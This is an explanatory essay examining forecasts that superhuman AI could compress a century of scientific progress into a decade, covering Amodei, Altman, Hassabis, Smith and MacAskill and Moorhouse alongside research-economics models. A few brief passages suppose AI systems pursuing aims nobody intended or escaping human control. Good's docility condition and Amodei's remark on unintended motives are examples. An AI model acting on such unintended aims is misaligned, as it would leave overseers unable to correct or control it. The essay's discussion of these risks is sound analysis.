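# What superhuman AI and human researchers could achieve together, and what such forecasts assume

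## What the forecasts assume and how a speed-up in research is measured

Forecasts of AI-accelerated science estimate how the pace of discovery would change if very large numbers of AI systems outperformed the best human experts and worked alongside human researchers. The best-known claim is that a century of progress in biology and medicine could fit into about a decade. It comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, on what AI could do for the world if its development goes well. Testing the claim requires deciding how capable the AI systems are, how they and human researchers divide the work, and what counts as a year of progress.

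### Early versions of the idea

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) was among the first to describe research as joint work by people and computers. In the partnership he described, people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers search, calculate, plot and test models against data. His evidence was a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For example, he spent hours converting six sets of measurements to a comparable form, and then needed a few seconds to see what they meant.

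Licklider admitted that one man's diary is thin evidence, but it can be used to estimate a speed-up. If a machine did the 85 per cent instantly, the other 15 per cent would still take as long as before, so the whole job would go 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times faster. A better machine could not raise that figure while a person kept the remaining 15 per cent. Licklider did not expect people to keep it for ever. He conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that the partnership would have perhaps 15 good years, though he said the number could as easily be 10 or 500.

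Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart took a broader view of what could be improved. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) treated a trained person and their tools, language and methods as one system. He imagined an architect designing a building at a screen while a computer "clerk" works out that a planned window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart doubted that intelligence was what limited most people's effectiveness, so he looked for gains in equipment and working methods. He also advised researchers to pursue the quickest gains first, starting with computer programming, and use them to reach the next ones, which is an early form of the feedback loop that later writers expect from AI.

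Both men left people in charge, but the British mathematician I. J. Good did not. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, considered a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes this condition in full.

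Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. His claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow was also too strong. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that the explosion may not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if some other input runs short.

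### What "powerful AI" means

Amodei finds the usual term, "artificial general intelligence", imprecise and instead uses "powerful AI" for a system with six properties. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing, so it can prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch. It can use everything a person working at a computer can use, including text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can use these to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all more skilfully than the most capable human. It can complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to.

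Amodei also assumes that the system has no physical form but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed except when it has to wait for the outside world or other software. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. Amodei sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He based the speed estimate on the systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20.

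Powerful AI is therefore both faster and more capable than people, and these are separate advantages. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weakly" superhuman, and doubted that speed alone would achieve everything. A dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, might never produce a single human insight. A million copies of an AI working at ten times human speed would supply as many hours of work as ten million people, but how much they achieved would depend on how well they thought.

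In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated the definition and wrote that powerful AI might be one or two years away, or considerably further off. He also noted that the six properties don't specify the AI's motives. The geniuses in the datacenter might be wholly obedient, or they might have aims that nobody intended. A forecast of what they and human researchers could achieve together assumes that the AIs are willing to help.

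### Who directs the work

"Together" can describe quite different working arrangements, and each has its own ceiling on speed.

Licklider and Engelbart imagined people directing and AI assisting. In this arrangement, a scientist chooses the question, hands over the parts that a machine does well, and decides what the answer means. The scientist's time limits the speed-up, as in the 15 per cent calculation.

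AI could instead direct the research while people run the experiments. Amodei describes this for biology, where the system tells human researchers which experiments to do, as a principal investigator (the scientist who heads a laboratory) tells graduate students. Some version of this seems likely wherever research needs laboratory work that robots cannot yet do. The pace then depends on the number of trained people and instruments and the time each experiment takes, rather than on human judgement. Licklider already knew of systems roughly like this and did not admire them. Reversing another author's phrase, "mechanically extended man", he suggested calling them "humanly extended machines", in which people do mainly what engineers have failed to automate.

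In the most extreme case, AI does nearly everything, and people set goals and approve results. Amodei's argument implies this arrangement, since he wants AI to "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do". Human labour would then hardly limit the rate of work, but approval might, because a committee that needs a month to read a proposal would still need a month no matter how quickly AI produced it.

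The arrangement a field adopts depends on more than what AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do as well as people at equal cost from research that AI actually does, because regulation or slow adoption can keep people in jobs that a machine could fill. Arrangements could also differ between fields. Mathematics may need human labour least, while clinical medicine may need it for much longer.

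### Measuring the speed-up

The speed-up factor is the number of years of progress at the earlier pace divided by the years actually taken. A century of progress in a decade is a factor of 10, but Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years allows any factor from 5 (50 years in 10) to 20 (100 years in 5). He counts from when powerful AI exists, so the factor leaves out the years spent waiting for it. The factor also depends on what is measured. A field might make discoveries ten times faster while patients receive new treatments only twice as fast.

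Much of the disagreement over these numbers is about latency, which is how long one project takes, and throughput, which is how many projects finish per year. A hospital that runs a hundred five-year patient studies at once has a hundred times the throughput of a hospital that runs one, but each study still takes five years. The extra capacity is a large gain if the projects are independent, but it can't be used if each project needs the result of the one before. Amodei expects so much from parallel work because he believes that many, and perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology are independent of one another. He is still very sceptical of a century of progress in a single year, because he accepts that experiments need repeating and involve delays that can't be reduced.

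A related idea in economics is complements, inputs that are useful only alongside each other. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He suggests asking what would become the bottleneck if intelligence were plentiful. His candidates are the speed of the physical world, data, the unpredictability of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects intelligent systems to eventually find ways around many of these limits, for instance by inventing cell-based experiments that replace animal studies. The result over ten years therefore depends heavily on how soon they find them.

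An input's elasticity is the percentage change in output when that input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, one per cent more researchers yield about half a per cent more discoveries. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 over a large range, ten times the researchers yield only about 3.2 times the discoveries (the square root of ten). But when a bottleneck develops because one input has outgrown its complements, that input's elasticity falls towards zero.

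### The research production function

A research production function combines these ideas in one formula. Cunningham and colleagues start from a version that goes back to a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

new knowledge per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is research effort and A is the stock of existing knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues apply the formula to AI itself, so their A is the efficiency of AI algorithms. The exponent λ is the elasticity of discovery with respect to effort. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the discoveries. Below 1, some of the added effort is wasted because people or machines working at the same time duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β reflects how discovery gets harder as knowledge grows. The larger β is, the less existing knowledge helps in finding more.

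If research effort is held constant, β alone determines how the growth rate of knowledge changes in the long run. If β is above zero, knowledge still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year. If β is zero, the percentage stays the same, and if β is below zero, it rises without any added effort, so growth accelerates on its own. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors that β is clearly above zero, because steady growth has required more and more research effort. Better AI can itself supply more of that effort, which adds a second feedback loop to the formula.

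An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the exponents. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and β is 1, and that a field has 100 units of knowledge, to which researchers add 2 units, or 2 per cent, in the first year. With β at 1, yearly output depends only on effort. The aim is to do a century's work in ten years.

If a century of progress means another hundred years at 2 units a year, it totals 200 units. Fitting that into ten years requires 20 units a year, ten times the old output. Because output rises with the square root of effort, this rate requires a hundred times the effort.

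But people who speak of the earlier pace may well mean compound growth of 2 per cent a year, which would take the field from 100 units to about 724 in a century. Making that gain of 624 units in ten years would require about 31 times the old yearly output, and so nearly a thousand times the old effort. This is more than a constant pace would require, because yearly output also grows during the human century. To sustain 2 per cent growth, people would have had to increase their research effort about fiftyfold by the end of the century.

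The result is even more sensitive to λ. On the compounding reading, the necessary increase in effort would fall to about 31-fold if λ were 1 and rise to nearly a millionfold if λ were 0.25. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about what the decade would bring, because they hold different views on how well research divides among many workers.

The formula also favors optimistic forecasts because its only inputs are existing knowledge and effort. It has no separate term for microscopes, patients or the weeks that cells take to grow. Where these other inputs are scarce, λ shrinks as effort increases, and even a millionfold increase in effort might not be enough.

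### The chain of assumptions

A large speed-up across a whole field, with benefits that people outside research would notice, needs each of the following to hold.

1. Developers build systems that meet the definition of powerful AI, and have the chips and electricity to run them by the million at a price that research can bear.
2. The systems go on improving, either because they speed up their own development or because people keep adding money, staff and hardware.
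3. Extra research effort still yields discoveries when there is a hundred or a thousand times as much of it.
4. Researchers can shorten the slow physical steps, including clinical trials, or run them in parallel, or find substitutes for them.
5. Where the work still needs human hands, judgement or consent, people can supply them without holding up everything else.
6. Validation, the work of establishing that a result is correct, keeps pace with the production of results.
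7. The systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and people can notice and correct the cases in which they do not.
8. Companies, hospitals and governments bring the discoveries into ordinary use within the period of the forecast.

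## What the main forecasts say could be achieved

Amodei reached his figure for biology, 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, after rejecting two simpler answers. He thinks superior intelligence would not solve every scientific problem within days, because building hardware and running experiments takes time. He takes seriously the opposite view, that missing data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that better thinking would add very little, but he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much sooner. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later defended a related view in "AI as Normal Technology". Amodei concluded that the answer lies somewhere in between and differs from field to field, so he worked it out for biology, where he had been a researcher.

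### Amodei's argument for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei's argument starts from his estimate that biologists make roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique for measuring or altering living things precisely. He thinks these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. His examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR, advanced microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and optogenetics, which lets a researcher make a neuron fire by shining a light on it. He also includes CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient and reprogram them to attack a cancer, and a few ideas, such as the germ theory of disease.

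Amodei then argues that more talent would produce these discoveries faster. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than random search. Many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. The successful projects were often small or afterthoughts, so he infers that ingenuity mattered more than money. He also believes that most of the discoveries are independent, so a large workforce could pursue them at the same time. He concludes that better scientists could make hundreds more such discoveries, and guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast. He cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle, though he concedes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

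At ten major discoveries a year instead of one, biologists would make 50 to 100 of them in 5 to 10 years, as many as the old pace would have produced in 50 to 100 years. Extending this speedup to biology as a whole requires a further assumption about the rest of the field. If the major tools account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old rate, the field would move 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, close to the bottom of Amodei's range. Reaching the top would require the rest of biology to speed up too. Amodei expects it to, because he thinks that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the tools. But researchers need time to learn something with a new microscope, and more time to turn what they learn into a treatment, so a tool invented in the ninth year of the decade would contribute little by the tenth.

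Amodei calls these numbers guesses, and none of them comes from a data set. He suggests that a group of specialists should write a better-informed version. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse derive a similar factor from the growth of AI research labour.

### Whether past delays show a shortage of intelligence

Much of the argument rests on the claim that scientists could have made the great discoveries earlier, and CRISPR is the main example. Amodei writes that biologists had known of this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but that it took another 25 years for anyone to realize it could edit genes. If so, a cleverer reader of the same literature might have avoided most of that delay.

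The history is less favourable to him than that summary. In the 1980s, researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences that give CRISPR its name, but they did not know what the sequences were for. Experiments first showed in 2007 that they belong to an immune system, and in 2012 biochemists showed that it could be used to cut DNA at a chosen place. So most of the 25 years passed before anyone knew about the immune function, which is what makes the idea look obvious. A very intelligent system might have guessed the function sooner and proposed an experiment to check it, which would have been a real gain, but the experiment would still have been necessary.

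The examples were also chosen in hindsight. In 1990, the bacterial observation behind CRISPR was one of a great many unexplained observations, most of which led nowhere, and a scientist who wanted to find CRISPR early would have had to investigate many of the others too. Counting only the successes makes the missed opportunity look larger than it was and the search look easier.

The mRNA vaccine illustrates a different sort of delay. Amodei links to a profile of its inventor as an example of promising work held back for years because the scientific community would not support it. The inventor already had the idea but lacked money and other scientists' approval, and a million more people with good ideas could have met the same refusals. Powerful AI would help here if it made research so cheap that a promising project no longer needed a committee's backing, or if funders took its advice, but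 its intelligence alone would not guarantee either.

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the biology magazine Asimov Press, replied to Amodei within weeks in *Levers for Biological Progress*. He shares Amodei's ambition but thinks that many of the obstacles are physical rather than computational. For example, the only reliable way to find out whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a particular plant gene is to try it in the laboratory. He also describes glycoRNAs, RNA molecules with sugars attached, which biologists discovered only a few years ago because their standard methods for studying RNA had been filtering them out. More thought about the existing data could hardly have revealed these molecules, although someone might have asked earlier what those methods were removing.

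Amodei's essay already has a fair answer to this sort of objection, since the AI he describes would design new instruments and direct experiments as well as analyse results. But the past delays then show only that better judgement about which observation to follow up would have saved some years, not that it would have saved nine years in every ten. A more direct test would be to train an AI system only on papers published before some date, then count how many later discoveries and how many false leads it proposed.

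### A thousand years in ten, but not a hundred in one

Amodei considers whether the speed-up could be hundredfold instead of tenfold. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. This looks inconsistent at first, because 1,000 years of progress in ten years and 100 in one are both hundredfold speed-ups.

The time spent waiting for experimental results limits how quickly research can move. If a treatment needs three rounds of experiments that each take a year, and each round depends on the results of the last, no number of AI copies could finish it in one year. A century of progress in one year would require too many things, from animal experiments to new microscopes, to work the first time. Over ten years, however, researchers with enough laboratories could finish a thousand unrelated treatments of this kind.

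This explains how a decade could produce an enormous number of results, but a thousand years of ordinary science would also contain long chains of discoveries in which each made the next possible. If each discovery in a chain needs a year of experiments, a decade has room for only ten, unless AI shortens the experiments or learns to skip some of them. There also seem to be too few discoveries waiting to be made. At about one major discovery a year, a thousand years of progress means about a thousand, and Amodei speaks of hundreds. These would open the way to others, but the later discoveries would have to wait for the earlier ones. The tenfold forecast is much easier to defend because it needs only 50 to 100 major discoveries and shorter chains.

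### What he expects for health and lifespan

Amodei lists what the "compressed 21st century" might contain. He says that he used no rigorous method to make the list and that it will almost certainly prove wrong in its details, and he expresses reservations about most of the entries.

| Area | Expected within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | Amodei's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains could persist, and worldwide eradication also depends on poverty |
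| Cancer | Reductions of 95 per cent or more in cases and deaths "seem possible" | Probably the hardest disease to eliminate fully; some rare cancers may remain |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and a safer successor to CRISPR may cure most existing patients | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells may hold out longest |
| Alzheimer's disease | A good chance of eventual prevention by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
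| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune and other illness | Better treatment of most conditions | Few; he thinks most of these are easier than cancer |
| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the period |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | He is no expert in psychiatry, and conditions rooted in brain structure may be harder |
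| Everyday troubles such as poor focus or a quick temper | Drugs or other methods that let everyone's brain "behave a bit better" | None specific, and the prediction itself is vague |

Some of these entries go further than the trends he offers in support. For cancer, he notes that death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for the last few decades, and says this puts human science on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, the death rate would be 64 per cent lower after 50 years and 87 per cent lower after a hundred. A 95 per cent reduction would take about 148 years. He also predicts an equal fall in the number of people who get cancer, which the trend in deaths doesn't cover. A compressed century could do better than the old trend.

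The lifespan forecast has a larger gap between evidence and prediction. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century, so Amodei calls another doubling, to 150, "on trend". He acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children. That raises the average without making old people live any longer, whereas an average of 150 would require medicine to slow ageing itself. As evidence that this is possible, he cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and animals such as certain turtles that live for 200 years. Even if the best rat result carried over fully to people, it would supply only half of the increase he predicts. He thinks the most important missing piece may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, because researchers could then test a drug without waiting decades to see how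 long people live.

Amodei repeated the prediction at the World Economic Forum in January 2025, in remarks that appear in Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025). He reasoned that if ordinary science would double the human lifespan in a hundred years, and AI does a hundred years' work in five to ten, then a doubling in five to ten years is "not at all crazy". The inference is sound, but it doesn't support the premise that ordinary science would double the lifespan in a hundred years.

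He expects progress on mental illness from new drugs and genetics, finer tools for measuring and stimulating neurons, ideas about the brain borrowed from AI, and better behavioural treatment, perhaps including an AI "coach". He gives the same 5-to-10-year estimate as for the rest of biology, for the same reasons.

### His confidence outside biology, and what he leaves out

Amodei is less sure about what AI can achieve outside the laboratory. He is less confident that it can reduce poverty and inequality than that it can invent technology, because economies depend heavily on human choices and institutions. He is even less confident about peace and government, and sees no strong reason why AI should favour democracy over dictatorship. He says he has no clear answers on how people will find work and meaning. His phrase "a century in a decade" covers only the part of his essay in which he is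 most confident.

He also excludes mind uploading, the copying of a human brain into software. He thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles will probably prevent it within the forecast's ten years, even with powerful AI.

Some readers on the forum LessWrong, discussing Amodei's essay, found the forecast too cautious. One objected that Amodei seems to assume, without argument, that a million AIs would stay only slightly cleverer than the best humans for a decade. The scenario *AI 2027* has AI improving well past that point. Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but expects this to have a limited effect on other sciences because experiments and human institutions would still hold them back. This disagreement matters more than the one over CRISPR, because if later systems could avoid most of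 the physical delays, the ten years would bring well over a century of progress, and if they could not, further intelligence would add little.

By January 2026 Amodei's emphasis had shifted to the dangers, the subject of his follow-up essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (see the LessWrong review *On the Adolescence of Technology*). He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that his company's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans about four hours, with 50 per cent reliability. His definition of powerful AI requires it to complete tasks that take days or weeks.

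He had also written in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, so the forecast period would have ended between 2031 and 2036. If it came in 2027, the period would end between 2032 and 2037. The date doesn't affect the size of the predicted speed-up, but it does affect whether anyone who is ill now would benefit.

### Altman's forecast and the Erdős problems

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence. He expected systems that could produce novel insights to arrive in 2026 and, according to Xony's *Sam Altman on Singularity*, robots that work in the physical world to arrive possibly in 2027. He also raised the possibility of doing a decade of AI research in a year, or even a month, which would be 10 or 120 times faster.

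Altman bases his forecast on a set of feedback loops, which the newsletter fasterplease summarises in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. AI improves research, research yields better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI. Unlike Amodei, Altman doesn't examine which steps in a particular science would speed up. His main condition is that developers first solve alignment, so that AI systems pursue what people intend, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator thezvi objected that Altman's essay was an attempt to reassure people when the default outcome is plainly not fine.

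Before 2026 began, one claim that AI had already produced the predicted novel insights proved misleading. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that nobody had solved before, and had got part of the way with 11 more. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed these problems, and many remain unsolved. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke had first written, more carefully, that the problems were "listed as open". Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found solutions in the existing literature that Bloom had not known about, and Weil deleted the post.

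Weil's later claims were more modest. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, he said of groundbreaking new discoveries, "I don't think models are there yet." He argued that finding forgotten answers also speeds up research, because it keeps people from wasting time on problems that someone has already solved. This is reasonable and fits the original episode, but claiming that AI saves researchers time is much weaker than claiming that it makes discoveries people could not. The prediction in the article's title is similar, since Weil meant that a scientist who did not use AI heavily would be missing an opportunity by the end of the year.

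He still had grounds for optimism. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently reported that a newer model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved one Erdős problem "more or less autonomously", although he thought only 1 or 2 per cent of the open problems were easy enough for the AI tools of that time to solve with little help. By October 2026 OpenAI was announcing new results in mathematics, computer science and physics, so Altman's date for novel insights looks much more plausible than it did a year earlier. The company also described the results more carefully than Weil had. *AI-assisted science* (Reece, 2026) quotes it as calling the manuscripts "a form of raw research data", which outside experts would have to turn into scientific understanding.

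### Hassabis on curing disease

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the boldest claim about medicine in an April 2025 interview with CBS News, when he said that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He said that designing a single drug takes on average ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI could perhaps reduce this to months or even weeks. Cutting ten years to three months would be a 40-fold speedup. But the ten years usually include testing in patients as well as design, and designing a drug faster doesn't by itself make patients respond any sooner.

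Two days after the broadcast, Hassabis wrote more cautiously than he had spoken, posting that AI might "perhaps one day even solve all disease". ETV Bharat quoted the post under a much stronger headline, *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*. In the interview, he also said that AI systems could not yet come up with a new question or hypothesis. His forecast, like Amodei's, therefore concerns systems that did not exist when he made it.

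His later statements are broader. In February, Fortune (2026) attributed to him a 15-year timeline for using AI to solve "everything else". At a June event described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that artificial general intelligence could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, this change would take about a decade, the same period as in Amodei's forecast, but for the whole economy. He gave no calculation for either figure. He also warned of a race to the bottom among AI companies and asked for regulation quick enough to keep up.

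### Smith's golden age

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, gives more reasons for his forecast than Altman or Hassabis but does not estimate a speed-up factor. In *A golden age of science is coming*, Smith (2026) expects the next few decades to be an extraordinary time for science. He argues that as countries train more scientists, average ability falls, because the most able people tend to go into research first. He cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that this effect has lowered average researcher ability in the United States by 37 to 53 per cent. AI companies, he argues, can add researchers by building more computers, without a fall in quality and without the decades a person needs to reach the frontier of a field.

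This supports one of the weaker points in Amodei's argument. If a few exceptional people make most of the major discoveries, running many copies of an exceptional scientist might achieve a lot, even though hiring many more ordinary scientists would achieve little.

Smith also expects AI to eliminate the delay between an experiment and the theory that explains it, or to make it ten times shorter. He agrees that the theoretical part of research is typically short, which limits the gain. In his example, James Watson and Francis Crick needed about a year to work out the structure of DNA once they had the data. If theory takes a fifth of the time in some field and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole cycle becomes only about 1.2 times as fast. The gain is much larger where theory took decades, as it did in quantum physics. But Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* raises a doubt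 about those cases, because present AI predicts very well within an existing framework, while the great theoretical advances replaced the framework with a simpler one.

Some early evidence supports his third reason, that AI can read the whole scientific literature. OpenAI had thousands of AI agents each study the effect of disrupting one gene in the mouse brain and search the literature for an explanation. OpenAI, which sells the system, estimated that people working through the genes one at a time would have needed months to a year. The agents reproduced findings from human analyses and suggested new leads. Human experts who judged the leads blind broadly agreed with the agents about which were new and valuable. The leads have not yet been tested in experiments, so the speed-up applies to only one stage of research.

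Smith's forecast doesn't require AI to surpass people at everything. His earlier Noahpinion post, *Superintelligence is already here, today*, describes AI as "jagged", far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He writes that human researchers may remain necessary for long-term conceptual thinking, though he would bet against this lasting much longer. He also assumes that civilisation survives, though a golden age of science could as easily become one of bioterrorism.

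### Commercial interests and a comparison

Four of the five forecasters made their predictions while working for companies that sell AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, Altman runs OpenAI, and Weil led OpenAI's science team at the time. Hassabis runs Google's AI work and, as Fortune notes, a drug-discovery company called Isomorphic, so he would profit directly if people came to expect AI to cure disease. The fifth, Smith, takes many of his examples from announcements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

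Amodei raised this problem himself, writing that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) was harsher about Altman, comparing many of his statements to sales pitches. A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has such an interest, but the interest is a reason to give more weight to forecasts whose steps outsiders can check. Amodei's and Smith's are much easier to check than the other three.

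| Forecaster | Speed-up claimed | Fields | Role of people | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 | Biology, medicine and neuroscience | Carry out experiments that AI directs; take part in trials | Powerful AI exists, and most major discoveries are independent |
| Altman | Possibly a decade of research in a year or a month | AI research first, then science generally | Solve alignment and share out access | Superintelligence that is aligned, cheap and widely available |
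| Hassabis | Drug design in months or weeks instead of ten years; ten times the pace of the Industrial Revolution | Medicine, then the whole economy | Pose new questions, until AI can | More capable AI, and regulation that keeps pace |
| Weil | No factor; heavy use of AI by scientists during 2026 | Science and mathematics | Lead the research, with AI as a sparring partner | Scientists adopt the tools and check the answers |
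| Smith | No factor; a golden age lasting decades | Science generally | Perhaps long-term conceptual thinking | Civilisation survives, and returns do not diminish too soon |

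## How fast machine research labour could grow

Amodei arrived at a tenfold speed-up by counting discoveries. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reached a similar figure by estimating the size of the workforce. They start from the roughly ten million people who do research worldwide, whose combined effort grows by about 4 per cent a year and so doubles about every 18 years. AI capacity grows far faster. If AI systems came to do as much research as all these people and then kept multiplying at anything like the present rate, total research effort would rise enormously within a few years.

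MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by how many people, working remotely, it would take to make the same contribution. Parity is when that number equals the existing human research workforce. In March 2025 they thought parity was likely within two decades and possible well within one. Their calculation covers the years after parity, so it could be right about the speed-up even if parity came later than they expected.

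### Where the 25-fold growth comes from

The number of AI copies that companies can run depends on how much hardware they have for running models and how much of it each copy uses.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. As a cross-check, they note that the revenue of major AI companies was doubling or tripling each year, while a dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computing as the year before. If revenue doubled in a year, it would therefore pay for 2.7 times as much computing.

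They estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year, based mainly on falling prices. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models read and write. By early 2025 a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and cost about $0.04 per million tokens, 500 times less.

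Multiplying 2.5 by 10 gives 25 times as many copies each year. This assumes that developers use all the gains to run more copies at the same level of ability, and that the share of hardware used for research stays constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the result is probably too low, because developers could run fewer but cleverer models instead, and a cleverer model may be worth more than two ordinary ones.

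They also give a variant of 75 times a year that includes post-training enhancements, which are improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools or to reason at length before answering. Anthropic informally estimated that these were worth a further factor of three a year. But the 500-fold price fall is measured between finished models, so it already includes whatever post-training contributed to the cheaper model's score. Multiplying by three risks counting the same gain twice. Long reasoning also uses computing power, which leaves less for running other copies.

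The 25-fold figure also has a weakness. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the tenfold efficiency gain with a second argument, based on training. Each year, the largest training runs use about 4.5 times as much computing power, and better algorithms make that power go about three times as far, so effective training grows more than tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse then suppose that doubling effective training roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. But they calculate in a footnote that, for language models, halving that cost takes four times as much effective training. At that rate, a tenfold gain in training would cut running costs only about 3.2-fold, and the number of copies would grow about eightfold a year. The 25-fold figure therefore depends heavily on the price comparison.

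MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, because they compare a 2,400 per cent annual increase (25-fold growth) with a 4 per cent increase. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of only about 82, since AI effort would double about every 11 weeks and human effort every 18 years. Doubling times are the better comparison for forecasting progress, because in the research production function the long-run pace of discovery depends on how quickly effort doubles.

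### How long the growth could last

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before electricity and other limits stop them, probably within a decade. If algorithms improved in step, they would add a factor of about 1,000. Hardware for running models could also grow 10,000-fold over the decade. Together, these gains would multiply to a 100-billion-fold increase, or an average of a little over 12-fold a year.

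Some of this growth may be used up before parity, so MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two cases for the ten years that follow it.

| | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | No further growth | Doubles each year |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times a year | 5 times a year |
| Hardware for running models | Doubles each year | 2.5 times a year |
| AI research effort | 5 times a year, about ten million-fold in all | 25 times a year, about a hundred trillion-fold in all |

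The aggressive case, unlike the conservative one, includes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. They consider such a loop about as likely as not. Their summary mistakenly gives the conservative increase as ten billion-fold instead of the ten million-fold in their table. This does not change their conclusion, because even ten million-fold is much more than they think a century of progress in a decade requires.

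The web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds a warning that larger training runs may yield steadily less impressive results. It notes signs that returns to the first stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of text, were already falling faster than before. More of the improvement was coming from training models to reason, and those gains must eventually slow to the growth rate of computing power.

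MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine machine research labour starting at the equivalent of 100,000 expert human researchers. It would take about 17 months to match ten million people if it grew 25-fold each year, and a little over four years if it grew threefold each year.

### Why ideas get harder to find

More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of their study as in the early 1970s, so each researcher was contributing about one eighteenth as much to the growth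 rate.

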